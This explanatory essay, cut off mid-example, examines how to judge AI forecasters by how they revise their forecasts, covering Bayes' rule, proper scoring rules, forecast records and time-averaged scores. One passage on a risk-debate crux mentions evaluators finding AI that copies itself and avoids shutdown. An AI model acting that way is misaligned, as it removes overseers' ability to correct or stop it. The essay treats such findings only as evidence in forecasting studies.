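# Judging AI forecasters by how they revise their forecasts

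## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI forecasting means putting dates or probabilities on future developments in artificial intelligence, such as when a system will match human experts, what score it will reach on a test next year, or how likely it is to help someone build a weapon. Planners who rely on such forecasts can seldom check them in time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that nobody has a track record on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do), because AGI has not arrived. A good record on short-term, well-specified questions is of limited help, since someone who reliably forecasts next year's test scores may still be unreliable about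 the next decade.

Some people therefore argue that trust in a forecaster should depend less on their first forecast than on how they revise it. Suppose that at the start of 2025, two people forecast whether an AI system will reach a certain level of ability by the end of 2026. Ruth says 70% and Omar says 20%. Two important pieces of evidence come out over the following months. Ruth moves to 75% after seeing both, while Omar moves to 50% after the first and 80% after the second. An AI system does reach that level by the deadline. Omar started much further from the truth than Ruth but caught up with her. Both now have a forecast about 2030, and someone has to decide whose to use.

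### Whose forecasts

In practice, someone in Ruth's or Omar's position may be a timeline forecaster, who publishes a date, usually a median, for when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes such dates and reissues them every few months.

Survey panellists answer questions that someone else has written. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts questions to experts, superforecasters (people named for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. In a much larger survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class; by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress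 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A survey shows how individuals revise their forecasts only if the same people answer again, because the median of a fresh sample can move without anybody having changed their mind.

Threat analysts assess whether AI gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks, or whether a system might escape human control. They work in AI companies, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent groups such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do. They often judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level instead of giving a probability, which makes their judgements harder to score.

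### Three claims in one

"Trust the people who change their minds" can mean at least three things.

Judging forecasters by how they revise can mean trusting those who revise sooner, as measured by the delay between the publication of evidence and the revision that responds to it. But a short delay is good only if the evidence was informative. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply towards implying that the US Federal Reserve would not raise interest rates further. Superforecasters "barely budged" and were right, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and picked its own example, but one example is enough to show that forecasters who revise faster can be less accurate.

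The weakest version of judging forecasters by their revisions is to trust those who revise by more. It would rank Omar, who moved 60 points, above Ruth, who moved 5. Pavel Atanasov, a psychologist who studies prediction, explains in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes* that a jump from 40% to 80% may come from giving too much weight to the latest or most memorable information rather than from an open mind.

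Judging forecasters by their revisions can also mean trusting those who admit what they got wrong. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd attributes the error to doubting whether the faster trend since 2024 would last and to misreading how benchmark scores climb, and says both mistakes were corrected by the end of 2025. An outsider can check an admission like that because it gives the old number, the result, the cause and a date. The journalist Dylan Matthews is just as candid in *The AI people have been right a lot*, admitting that it was wrong to dismiss the people who took AI seriously early on. But Matthews reports having "updated, a lot", which is too vague to score.

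These habits need not go together. A forecaster can revise within hours without mentioning the earlier number, or apologise at length but keep the old forecast. Sometimes all three appear together, as they did in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would come before 2029; now all the authors thought 2027 likely. They also disclosed that, less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the probability of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now inferred was below 4%, and they listed possible explanations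 for the miss. The revision was prompt, large and frank, but none of those three claims provides a way to tell whether it was the right size.

### Why look at revisions at all

The simplest reason to judge forecasters by their revisions is that revisions accumulate while a question is still open, before accuracy can be measured. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) notes that accuracy data are missing for newly hired analysts and for anyone answering questions about disruptive technologies that resolve far in the future. In the geopolitical tournament it studied, patterns of revision indicated skill, as accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps, though most of the questions lasted months, not decades.

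The other reason is luck, since a first forecast on a single large question can be right by chance. A spectacular success can even be evidence of poor judgement. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived this from a formal model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. People who habitually make extreme predictions will eventually get one right, so the few who correctly predict an extreme outcome include many with poor judgement. One of the *Journal*'s forecasters, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

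Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the mathematical results of autumn 2026. The critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but how much that should raise anyone's trust in his next forecast depends on his other forecasts. This caution applies less to people who were right on many separate questions, and Matthews says this of those who took AI seriously early.

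### The forecaster with less to revise

Ruth can reply that she revised less because she was less wrong to begin with. Tournament data support her, as Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters with greater initial accuracy "needed—and made—smaller updates". Ranking people higher for larger revisions would therefore reward inaccurate first forecasts.

Jenkins and Cardei (2026) state the objection precisely in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, using language models as the forecasters. They gave seven models forty questions whose answers were already settled, at four levels of evidence from none to a full briefing, and fitted a line to the probability each model put on the true answer. If a forecast only moves towards the truth, the slope of that line cannot exceed 0.4 times the gap between the starting probability and 100%. A model that starts at 50% can therefore have a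 slope of up to 20 percentage points per level, while one that starts at 90% can have a slope of at most 4, however well it uses the evidence.

The remedy is to compare forecasters who started with the same accuracy. When Jenkins and Cardei controlled for starting accuracy, the link between early gains and a good final score became about three times as strong. So the objection rules out raw size as a measure, but revising is still a useful sign. The evidence is thin, since it comes from seven programs and no people.

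The experiment also suggests a problem with judging forecasters in hindsight. The models appeared about four times as responsive when the program that wrote the briefings was given the outcome as when it was not. The program may have slanted the evidence when it had the outcome, or it may simply have written weaker briefings without it. In both cases, a critic who knows the outcome and lists the signs a forecaster should have heeded is likely to list signs that were less clear at the time than they seem now.

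### How far the evidence should move a forecast

To say whether Ruth moved too little, one needs a standard for how far she should have moved. Bayes' rule supplies it. In its most convenient form the rule uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Omar's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the first piece of evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 makes them 1 to 1, or 50%. A second piece of the same strength makes them 4 to 1, or 80%, so Omar revised his forecast exactly as the rule requires.

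Ruth revised her forecast too little. Her initial 70% is odds of 7 to 3, and the same two pieces of evidence multiply those odds by 16, giving 112 to 3, or about 97%. Because she started nearly right, she could add at most 30 points, but the evidence still warranted adding about 27, and she added only 5.

She can still dispute the ratios. Multiplying by 4 twice is correct only if the second piece of evidence, once the first is known, is still four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Two newspaper reports of the same test result, for example, count as one piece of evidence. Forecasters who disagree often accept the arithmetic but differ over how surprising an observation would have been if the other side were right.

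A likelihood ratio below 1 lowers the odds. Evidence therefore disconfirms a forecaster's view when that view made it less likely than a rival view did, so identifying disconfirming evidence takes two probabilities. The figure of under 4% that Lifland and colleagues disclosed is one of them. If a view gave an event 4% and a rival gave it 20%, the event's occurrence cuts the view's odds relative to the rival by a factor of five, but those odds would rise if the rival had given it 1%.

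One observation against a belief doesn't have to overturn it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Update Yourself Incrementally* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Someone who correctly believes this should still expect tails about once in twenty throws, and should respond to it by lowering their confidence a little and waiting for more evidence. Yudkowsky also states a constraint that follows from the rule: expected shifts up and down must balance, so a forecaster who expects, on average, to move in one direction should already have moved. Suppose Omar gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and is waiting for a test result that has an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The result will appear 32% of the time and raise his forecast to 50%. The other 68% of the time, its absence will lower his forecast to about 6%. The average of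 the two, weighted by how often each happens, is the 20% he started with.

### How good a probability was

We can use Bayes' rule to judge how a forecaster revises a forecast, but we need outcomes to judge the forecasts themselves, and a single outcome cannot show that a 70% forecast was wrong.

Over many questions, one can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 20% on fifty questions, about ten of the events should occur. Calibration is necessary, but it is easy to achieve with uninformative forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the most widely taught score, discusses ten rain forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. Saying 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide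 when to carry an umbrella.

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason for "hedging" or "playing the system". Statisticians now call such a formula a proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) mentions a natural-looking formula that is not proper, the linear score, which is still in common use. It equals the probability given to the actual outcome. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.58 by saying 70%, but can raise that to 0.70 by exaggerating to 100%.

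The Brier score uses squared error. For a yes-or-no question it is 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. On Brier's ten occasions the constant 30% would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19, which is the credit for telling wet periods from dry ones. To see that the rule is proper, let q be what a forecaster believes and x what the forecaster says:

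expected score = 2q(1 − x)² + 2(1 − q)x²

= 2(x − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on x, and the first is zero only when x equals q, so reporting anything other than an honest forecast makes the expected score worse.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also proper, and closer to zero is better.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
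|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0002 | −0.01 |
| 80% | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 1.28 | −1.61 |
| 10% | 1.62 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 1.96 | −4.61 |

Definitions of these scores vary between publications. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) define a Brier score half the size of the one used here and a log score with the opposite sign. They also report that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another well-known site, uses the log score.

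Ruth has a much better Brier score than Omar on first forecasts, 0.18 against 1.28, but Omar has the better score on last forecasts, 0.08 against 0.125. Who forecast better therefore depends on which forecasts count and how long each one stood.

The choice of scoring rule can also matter. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose ten events all happen. One forecaster gave 99% to nine of them and 1% to the tenth, while another gave 65% to every one. The first has the better average Brier score (0.20 against 0.25) but the worse average log score (−0.47 against −0.43), because the log score's penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The choice between these rules can therefore largely determine the grade of an analyst who puts 1% on a catastrophe that then occurs.

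## Keeping a record that shows whether a revision is honest

Applying Bayes' rule or the scoring rules requires dated numbers, and people remember their own forecasts badly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who graded political experts' predictions for some twenty years, found that they recalled their past forecasts as more accurate than they were, and their rivals' as less accurate. In a review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that this bias was worse among experts with the most rigid views. Anyone who wants to judge revisions therefore needs a forecast record, the full dated sequence of one forecaster's answers to one question. If the forecaster hasn't published one, the reader has to compile it.

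### What to write down

Each record needs an exact question and a resolution criterion, the test that will settle the answer. "AI will match human engineers by 2027" is too vague, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether it had come true. The forecaster would need to specify which engineers, which tasks, who decides, and the exact deadline.

The forecast should be a number. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. If Omar had said only that AI "might" reach the level in question, he could have gone from 20% to 80% without changing his wording. When the question is about a date, the forecaster should give quantiles, such as the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. Two people with the same median can disagree widely about the next two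 years, which may be the only period a planner cares about.

Many forecasts hold only under certain conditions, and the record should name them. A condition such as "unless a government halts the training of large models" works better than "all else equal", because anyone can check whether a government has done so. Outside a laboratory, other things always change, so "all else equal" doesn't help. The forecaster should also write down what evidence would change the forecast, and by how much.

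Omar's record might look like this:

| Date of forecast | Probability | Evidence behind it | Evidence published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2025 | 20% | (first forecast) | | |
| 14 April 2025 | 50% | First test result | 10 April 2025 | 4 days |
| 1 September 2025 | 80% | Second test result | 2 August 2025 | 30 days |

The last column gives the delay before each revision. Omar's second delay is much longer than his first, but he may have changed his mind in early August and published on the first of the next month. Forecasters who publish on a schedule should give both the date they changed their mind and the date they published. They should also make an entry when they have considered new evidence and kept the same forecast. Without such entries, nobody can tell whether Ruth considered the evidence and kept her forecast or had stopped looking.

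Outsiders can keep part of the record. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) tags daily AI news with the numbered forecasts it bears on and archives a copy of each source. But a tagged story may not be evidence about the forecast. The site linked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 to a forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, whose deadline had passed almost a year earlier. News on the same subject is evidence about a forecast only if the question is still open and the news makes one answer more likely.

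### When the question changes

A changed forecast is a revision only if the question has stayed the same, and with AGI it often hasn't. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a history of his and Daniel Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI, going back to 2018, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The record is careful, and most of Kokotajlo's entries have a quotation and a link, but the entries are about different events. One from 2020 gives a 50% chance that "the point of no return" will come by 2030. One from 2023 is about the automation of 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely, and one from April 2025 is about an "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up as AI improves AI. These events could be years apart, so some of the change between entries may come from the wording of the question.

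The oldest entries are also reconstructions. Lifland guessed Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 from the 30% chance by 2040 that Kokotajlo had entered on Metaculus. Lifland also admits he forgot why his own median fell in mid-2024. A history like this is still worth having, but an entry reconstructed years later deserves less weight than one the forecaster dated at the time.

Forecasters should be able to replace a bad definition with a better one. When they do, they can answer the question under both definitions on the same day, then close the old record and open a new one. The difference between the two answers shows how much of the apparent change in the forecast comes from the new definition.

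### The most likely year and the median year

A forecaster can also give two different dates in answer to the same question without changing the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and 47% of arriving later or never, with no later year above 8%. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2030, because only 45% of the probability lies before then. Timelines often have this lopsided shape, since AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take many decades. If the forecaster gave the mode on Monday and the median on Tuesday, both answers would be truthful, but a journalist who compared them would report a three-year delay.

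Much the same thing happened with *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, and it says several newspapers then compared its old mode with the new model's output at median settings. Even that output is not quite a median forecast, because setting every input to its median can give a noticeably different date from the median of many simulated runs. Some reports also mistook the default display on the model's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view.

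Kokotajlo did revise towards later dates, but his median moved only from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. The group accepted that the comparison was "tricky", because it had not shown its old medians or its new mode prominently. It has since published modes, medians and model outputs in separate columns, and distinguished the model's outputs from each author's own views.

### Making a claim that can fail

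In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Later that year Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to turn this into a claim that events could refute, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

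Greenblatt had to guess how sure Anthropic was. Anthropic wrote "we expect" on its blog but "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" in its formal submission, and the essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the blog cited was more tentative still. Greenblatt settled on about 50%. He inferred that the predicted systems would be able to run AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote work in a company's scientific research in most fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If it is obvious by the start of July 2027 that AI systems can do none of these, he will count the prediction as false. The test is generous, because July is late for "early 2027". It also doesn't cover the case where AI can do one of the three but not the others.

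Greenblatt's probability for powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6%, and Anthropic's was presumably 50%. These two numbers let us calculate in advance how much the result should count as evidence for either view. The odds will move in Greenblatt's favour by a factor of a little under 2 if the prediction fails (94% to 50%), and in Anthropic's favour by a factor of about 8 if it succeeds (50% to 6%). Greenblatt says that one failure shouldn't count for much, but he thinks it very important that those who made the prediction admit the failure and revise.

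Greenblatt looked for earlier tests because waiting until mid-2027 would leave little time to act on the answer. One was Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thought this had not come true, but also that it was a poor test, because the share of lines that AI writes has no clear relation to how much more useful work gets done. Anthropic's staff had reported speed-ups of only 20–40% when AI was probably writing most of their committed code.

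He therefore built his own milestones. He took the *AI 2027* scenario, compressed it to about 60% of its length so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027, and read off what should happen on the way:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes, by the time a person would need |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
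| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row. The two views therefore implied different results within months, and anyone with access to the companies could start checking them. The weakness is that Anthropic never endorsed these milestones, which assume fairly smooth progress. Someone who expected a late breakthrough could see every milestone missed and still be right about 2027.

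Greenblatt also wrote down how he would revise. If June 2026 matched the table, he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15%, a likelihood ratio of a little under 3. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move to slightly later dates. He pointed out that this is consistent with the rule that expected shifts must balance, since a likely small move in one direction can offset an unlikely large move in the other. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than in the table, he said only that he would move to earlier dates.

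### A revision in writing

Progress was faster than Greenblatt expected, and within months he revised his forecast toward faster progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) ("SWE" is software engineering), he gives both his old probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, about 15%, and his new one, a bit below 30%. He says he changed his mind mostly in February 2026 and refined the numbers in March, so a reader can estimate the delay.

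He gave specific reasons. Two new models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, had exceeded his expectations. He didn't treat that as strong evidence, since some models are bound to be big improvements, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations too. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. He now expected companies to train models with much more computing power in 2026.

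Greenblatt also identifies a specific error in his estimate of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. He had expected the horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's test tasks. He revised the ratio to around 20 and thought well over 100 was plausible. He had missed that easy checking both helps companies train the model and lets the model write tests for its own work and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision along the way seldom makes the whole task fail.

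The post includes evidence on the other side, such as AI's poor judgement on less well-defined work. Greenblatt thought this judgement was improving much more slowly than AI's other abilities. He admits that his numbers are unstable and that he had moved somewhat towards later dates in the preceding week, just from thinking more.

Greenblatt's definition had also changed, but he says so. One of the new milestones is "parity", the point at which a company would do better to fire all its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Parity is easier to reach than full automation, and he gives it a 30% chance by the end of 2028, compared with perhaps 26% for full automation. The like-for-like revision is therefore from 15% to 26%, and a reader who used the 30% figure instead would overstate the increase by more than a third. Going from 15% to 26% almost exactly doubles the odds, so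 Greenblatt in effect gave the new evidence a likelihood ratio of 2. Critics who think he revised too much or too little can dispute that figure.

### Excuses, and when to accept them

Tetlock's experts found it hard to make admissions like Greenblatt's. For part of his study, Tetlock asked them how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. After the event, he could use Bayes' rule to work out how far their confidence should have moved and compare that with how far it did. He also sorted experts by their style of thinking into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own.

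When their forecasts were wrong, hedgehogs changed their confidence by 19% of the amount Bayes' rule required and foxes by 59%, according to both LeCompte and Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. If an expert is 80% confident in a view under which the actual outcome had a 20% chance, and the outcome had a 60% chance under the rival view, the expert's confidence should fall to 57%. A typical fox's would fall only to about 66%, and a typical hedgehog's to about 76%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

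When their forecasts were right, hedgehogs moved 80% of the required distance and foxes 60%. Foxes therefore revised too little by about the same proportion whether the news was good or bad for them, while hedgehogs moved four times as much of the required distance after good news as after bad. Even when the right size of each revision is in dispute, a reader can check a forecast record to see whether the forecaster moves as readily after a bad surprise as after a good one.

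When their forecasts failed, experts justified keeping their views with what Tetlock calls belief-system defences, of which LeCompte lists seven. None of these defences changes the failed forecast's score, but each can be a fair reason for revising less.

"Only the timing was off" is the explanation for a missed forecast that AI forecasters are most likely to need. It is fair if the forecaster set out in advance the steps leading to the event, and those steps are happening in the expected order but late. The revised forecast should have its own probability and deadline. If the steps haven't happened either, the forecast was wrong about more than timing.

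A forecaster who claims to have been almost right should be able to point to a measurement. If they forecast that a model would score 90% on a test and it scored 88%, the miss was small by a standard everyone had accepted beforehand. The claim that some event "nearly happened" is much harder to check. One test is whether the forecaster would allow a rival the same excuse, and Tetlock's hedgehogs often wouldn't. Tetlock also tried giving partial credit for near misses, but hedgehogs scored as well as foxes only when he gave implausibly large amounts of it.

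A forecaster can fairly blame a missed forecast on an unlikely outside shock if the record listed that shock among the forecast's conditions. In the 2026 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt writes that his forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down, so a government order to stop training would excuse a miss. A shortage of memory chips would be a weaker excuse, because he had already allowed for limits on production.

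Some forecasters object that the test was flawed. This objection is most believable when they raised it before the result, or when the result was in their favour. Greenblatt's complaint about counting lines of code meets the second condition, because he thought Anthropic had failed the test he was criticising.

A single missed forecast can be bad luck, since events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. But if only half of the many events that a forecaster rated at 80% happen, the forecaster is overconfident. With a single large question, the reader has to look at the reasoning instead, and a forecast can be defensible on the evidence even when the work behind it should have been better. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes a passage on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure of the US intelligence agencies over Iraq's supposed weapons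 of mass destruction. Jervis concluded that their judgement had been both reasonable and wrong, but he still did not excuse the agencies.

Threat analysts may say they made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger does less harm than missing it. That can justify taking precautions, but not reporting a higher probability than they believe. Someone who believes a catastrophe has a 5% chance may have good reason to spend heavily on preventing it, but should still report 5%. Readers can guard against this confusion by asking for the probability and the recommendation separately, before anyone knows the outcome.

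The remaining defence is that the future is hopelessly unpredictable. A forecaster can fairly use it only if they gave wide quantiles from the start or, after giving narrow ones, make the next set much wider.

### Naming the evidence in advance

Most of these arguments are easier to settle if the forecaster says in advance what evidence would count. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100. The concerned group gave a median probability of 20% and the sceptics 0.12% (Rosenberg, 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). The two groups worked together to find cruxes, or questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, and concentrated on those that would resolve by 2030.

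One of the strongest cruxes, or questions whose answers would change people's forecasts, was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* explains that theoretical arguments mostly didn't persuade the sceptics, but real demonstrations would. The concerned group would change their forecasts if several more years of progress passed without such a finding.

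The institute recorded these commitments as conditional forecasts, and its published data, in Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, list them by participant, camp and crux. A conditional forecast is the probability someone would give if a particular thing turned out to be true. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, sees a 20% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities, and would go to 3% if they did. The forecast without the finding must then be 0.5%, so that the average comes back to where it started:

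(20% × 3%) + (80% × 0.5%) = 1%

A sceptic who forecasts 1% today, and promises to go up to 3% after the finding but stay at 1% without it, has made a mistake. If the finding has a 20% chance of appearing, those two forecasts average 1.4%, and today's forecast should equal that average. Either today's forecast is too low or the promised ones are too high. Others can catch this mistake when forecasters say in advance what they would forecast with and without the finding. Forecasters who give the same number for both can't later present the result as support for their view.

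The participants did not expect to move much. The institute calculated that one of the best cruxes would close the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5% on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Most of their disagreement was about things that no test before 2030 would settle. A sceptic whose forecast has risen by only a point by 2030 may be revising it as promised, so it would be unfair to call them stubborn. Even honest revisions over a few years may reveal little about which side's forecast for the century is right.

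### How audiences treat a changed mind

Forecasters who keep such a record may get little thanks for it. Tetlock found that more overconfident experts tended to be more prominent in the media, which favoured decisive hedgehogs over foxes who hedged. LeCompte recounts that the public seldom has the time or means to check forecasts, and so relies on fame, institutional affiliation and the detail of a scenario, all of which may be associated with lower accuracy. These findings are about political experts and concern confidence more than revision. But coverage of *AI 2027* suggests that a public revision can become the story. One headline ended "Now He's Changing His Timeline". If readers treat every revision as an admission of failure, forecasters have a reason to make the next one quietly.

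A reader can check a published revision against this list. The forecaster should:

- give the old forecast and the new one, with dates, for the same question
- answer both versions if the definition has changed
- compare a median with a median, and one person's view with the same person's earlier view
- name the evidence, when it came out, and how likely it was on the old view and on a rival's
- admit what the old forecast got wrong, and mention any evidence that points the other way
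- use no excuse that they would refuse a rival
- state what would move the forecast next, in either direction, and how far.

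## Scoring a forecast over its whole life

Ruth had the better first forecast and Omar the better last one. To choose between them, a scorer has to weight every forecast by how long it stood. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, scored thousands of forecasters this way between 2011 and 2015, in the geopolitical tournament that it won.

### A score for every day

Atanasov and colleagues describe the project's scoring method. After a question closed, the project calculated a Brier score for each day it had been open, using the forecast that stood on that day. A forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, so someone who said 60% on Monday and revised on Friday was scored on 60% for four days. For any days before a person's first forecast, the project filled in the average score of the people in the same experimental group who answered the question. The time-averaged score is the mean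 of all these daily scores.

Suppose a question runs for 100 days and the answer is announced as yes on the last day. Forecaster A gives a 60% probability of yes until day 70, then 90%. Forecaster B gives 20% until strong evidence comes out on day 20, then 90%.

| Forecaster | Days | Forecast | Brier score on each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–70 | 60% | 0.32 |
| A | 71–100 | 90% | 0.02 |
| B | 1–20 | 20% | 1.28 |
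| B | 21–100 | 90% | 0.02 |

A's average = (70 × 0.32 + 30 × 0.02) / 100 = 0.230

B's average = (20 × 1.28 + 80 × 0.02) / 100 = 0.272

A wins, despite taking 50 days longer to respond to the evidence. A day at 20% adds 1.26 more to B's total penalty than a day at 90%, while a day at 60% adds only 0.30 more to A's, so one day at 20% adds about as much as four days at 60%. A's 70 days at 60% are therefore equivalent to about 17 days at 20%. B would have won if the evidence had come out before about day 17 and B had revised at once. Because the evidence came out on day 20, B would have lost even if it had jumped straight to 100%, which would have given it an average of 0.256.

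The time-averaged score already rewards both a good start and a quick revision, on the same scale, so anyone who wants to favour quick revision doesn't need to add a bonus for speed. If A had also moved to 90% on day 20, A's average would have been 0.080. A's delay therefore added 0.150 to A's average, and B's worse start added 0.192 to B's.

If the answer had been no, however, B's prompt move to 90% would have given B an average score of 1.312, compared with 0.990 for A, who spent most of the question at 60%. When the answer is yes, A also has the better log score, −0.389 to B's −0.406, though B would have the better one by revising on day 18 or earlier.

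### Days without a forecast

Metaculus also averages over time, but it uses the log score. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, its Baseline score rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty about the right answer earns 100. For a yes-or-no question, if p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, this means

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Metaculus gives the example of a question open for five days that resolves yes. A forecaster enters at 40% on day 2, then moves to 70% on day 3 and 80% on day 5. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. In practice, Metaculus counts the exact time each forecast stood, not whole days. It accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897, and one confident mistake can cancel almost nine perfect answers. On this scale, A's record scores +44 and B's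 scores +41.

The zero on day 1 arises because Metaculus gives forecasters a score of zero for the time before they enter, which can matter a great deal. Suppose forecaster C makes no forecast for 20 days and then enters at 90%. C gets a Baseline score of +68. Under the Good Judgment Project's rule, if the group's average Brier score over those 20 days was 0.40, C would get a Brier average of 0.096. Both results are far better than A's or B's, although C's forecasts from day 21 onwards are the same as B's.

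Neither rule encourages people to stay silent, though, because B couldn't know on day 1 that the answer would be yes. Someone who thinks the probability is 20% expects a Baseline score of +28 from forecasting it, compared with 0 for staying silent. Under the Good Judgment Project's rule, forecasters who thought they could beat the group's average had a reason to submit a forecast right away.

But people who publish AI forecasts on their own websites face no such rule, so they choose when to start. A reader who compares two of these forecasters should use only the days on which both had a standing forecast. On those days, B and C tie. The reader can then separately report the share of the question's life that each forecaster covered, which Metaculus calls coverage. A forecast on Metaculus may also lapse before the question closes, because the site automatically withdraws some predictions.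 Metaculus announced changes to that system in June 2025.

Metaculus chose time-averaging because it wants forecasts that are accurate at every moment, but it concedes that people with good judgement may score badly because they had no time to revise. The alternative, which Metaculus calls a spot score, grades only the forecast standing at one chosen time. The blog Astral Codex Ten used one for its *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which ranked everyone on the forecasts they had standing on 17 January. Entrants could keep revising all year, but revisions after that date didn't affect the contest.

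How good a forecasting record looks depends partly on when the forecasts are scored. In 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *exploring metaculus community predictions* pointed out that Metaculus's track-record page, by default, scored the crowd's forecasts at resolution. This gave a better Brier score than scoring them at all times, as one would expect, since much of the relevant news is available by then. Readers therefore need to know which moment a forecaster's or site's advertised score refers to.

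### Questions that can end early

A time average can go wrong if how long a question stays open depends on the answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) give an example in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. An event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it happens, the question closes at once. If it doesn't, the question stays open for the rest of the year and then resolves no. A forecaster gives a probability of p for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% from then on.

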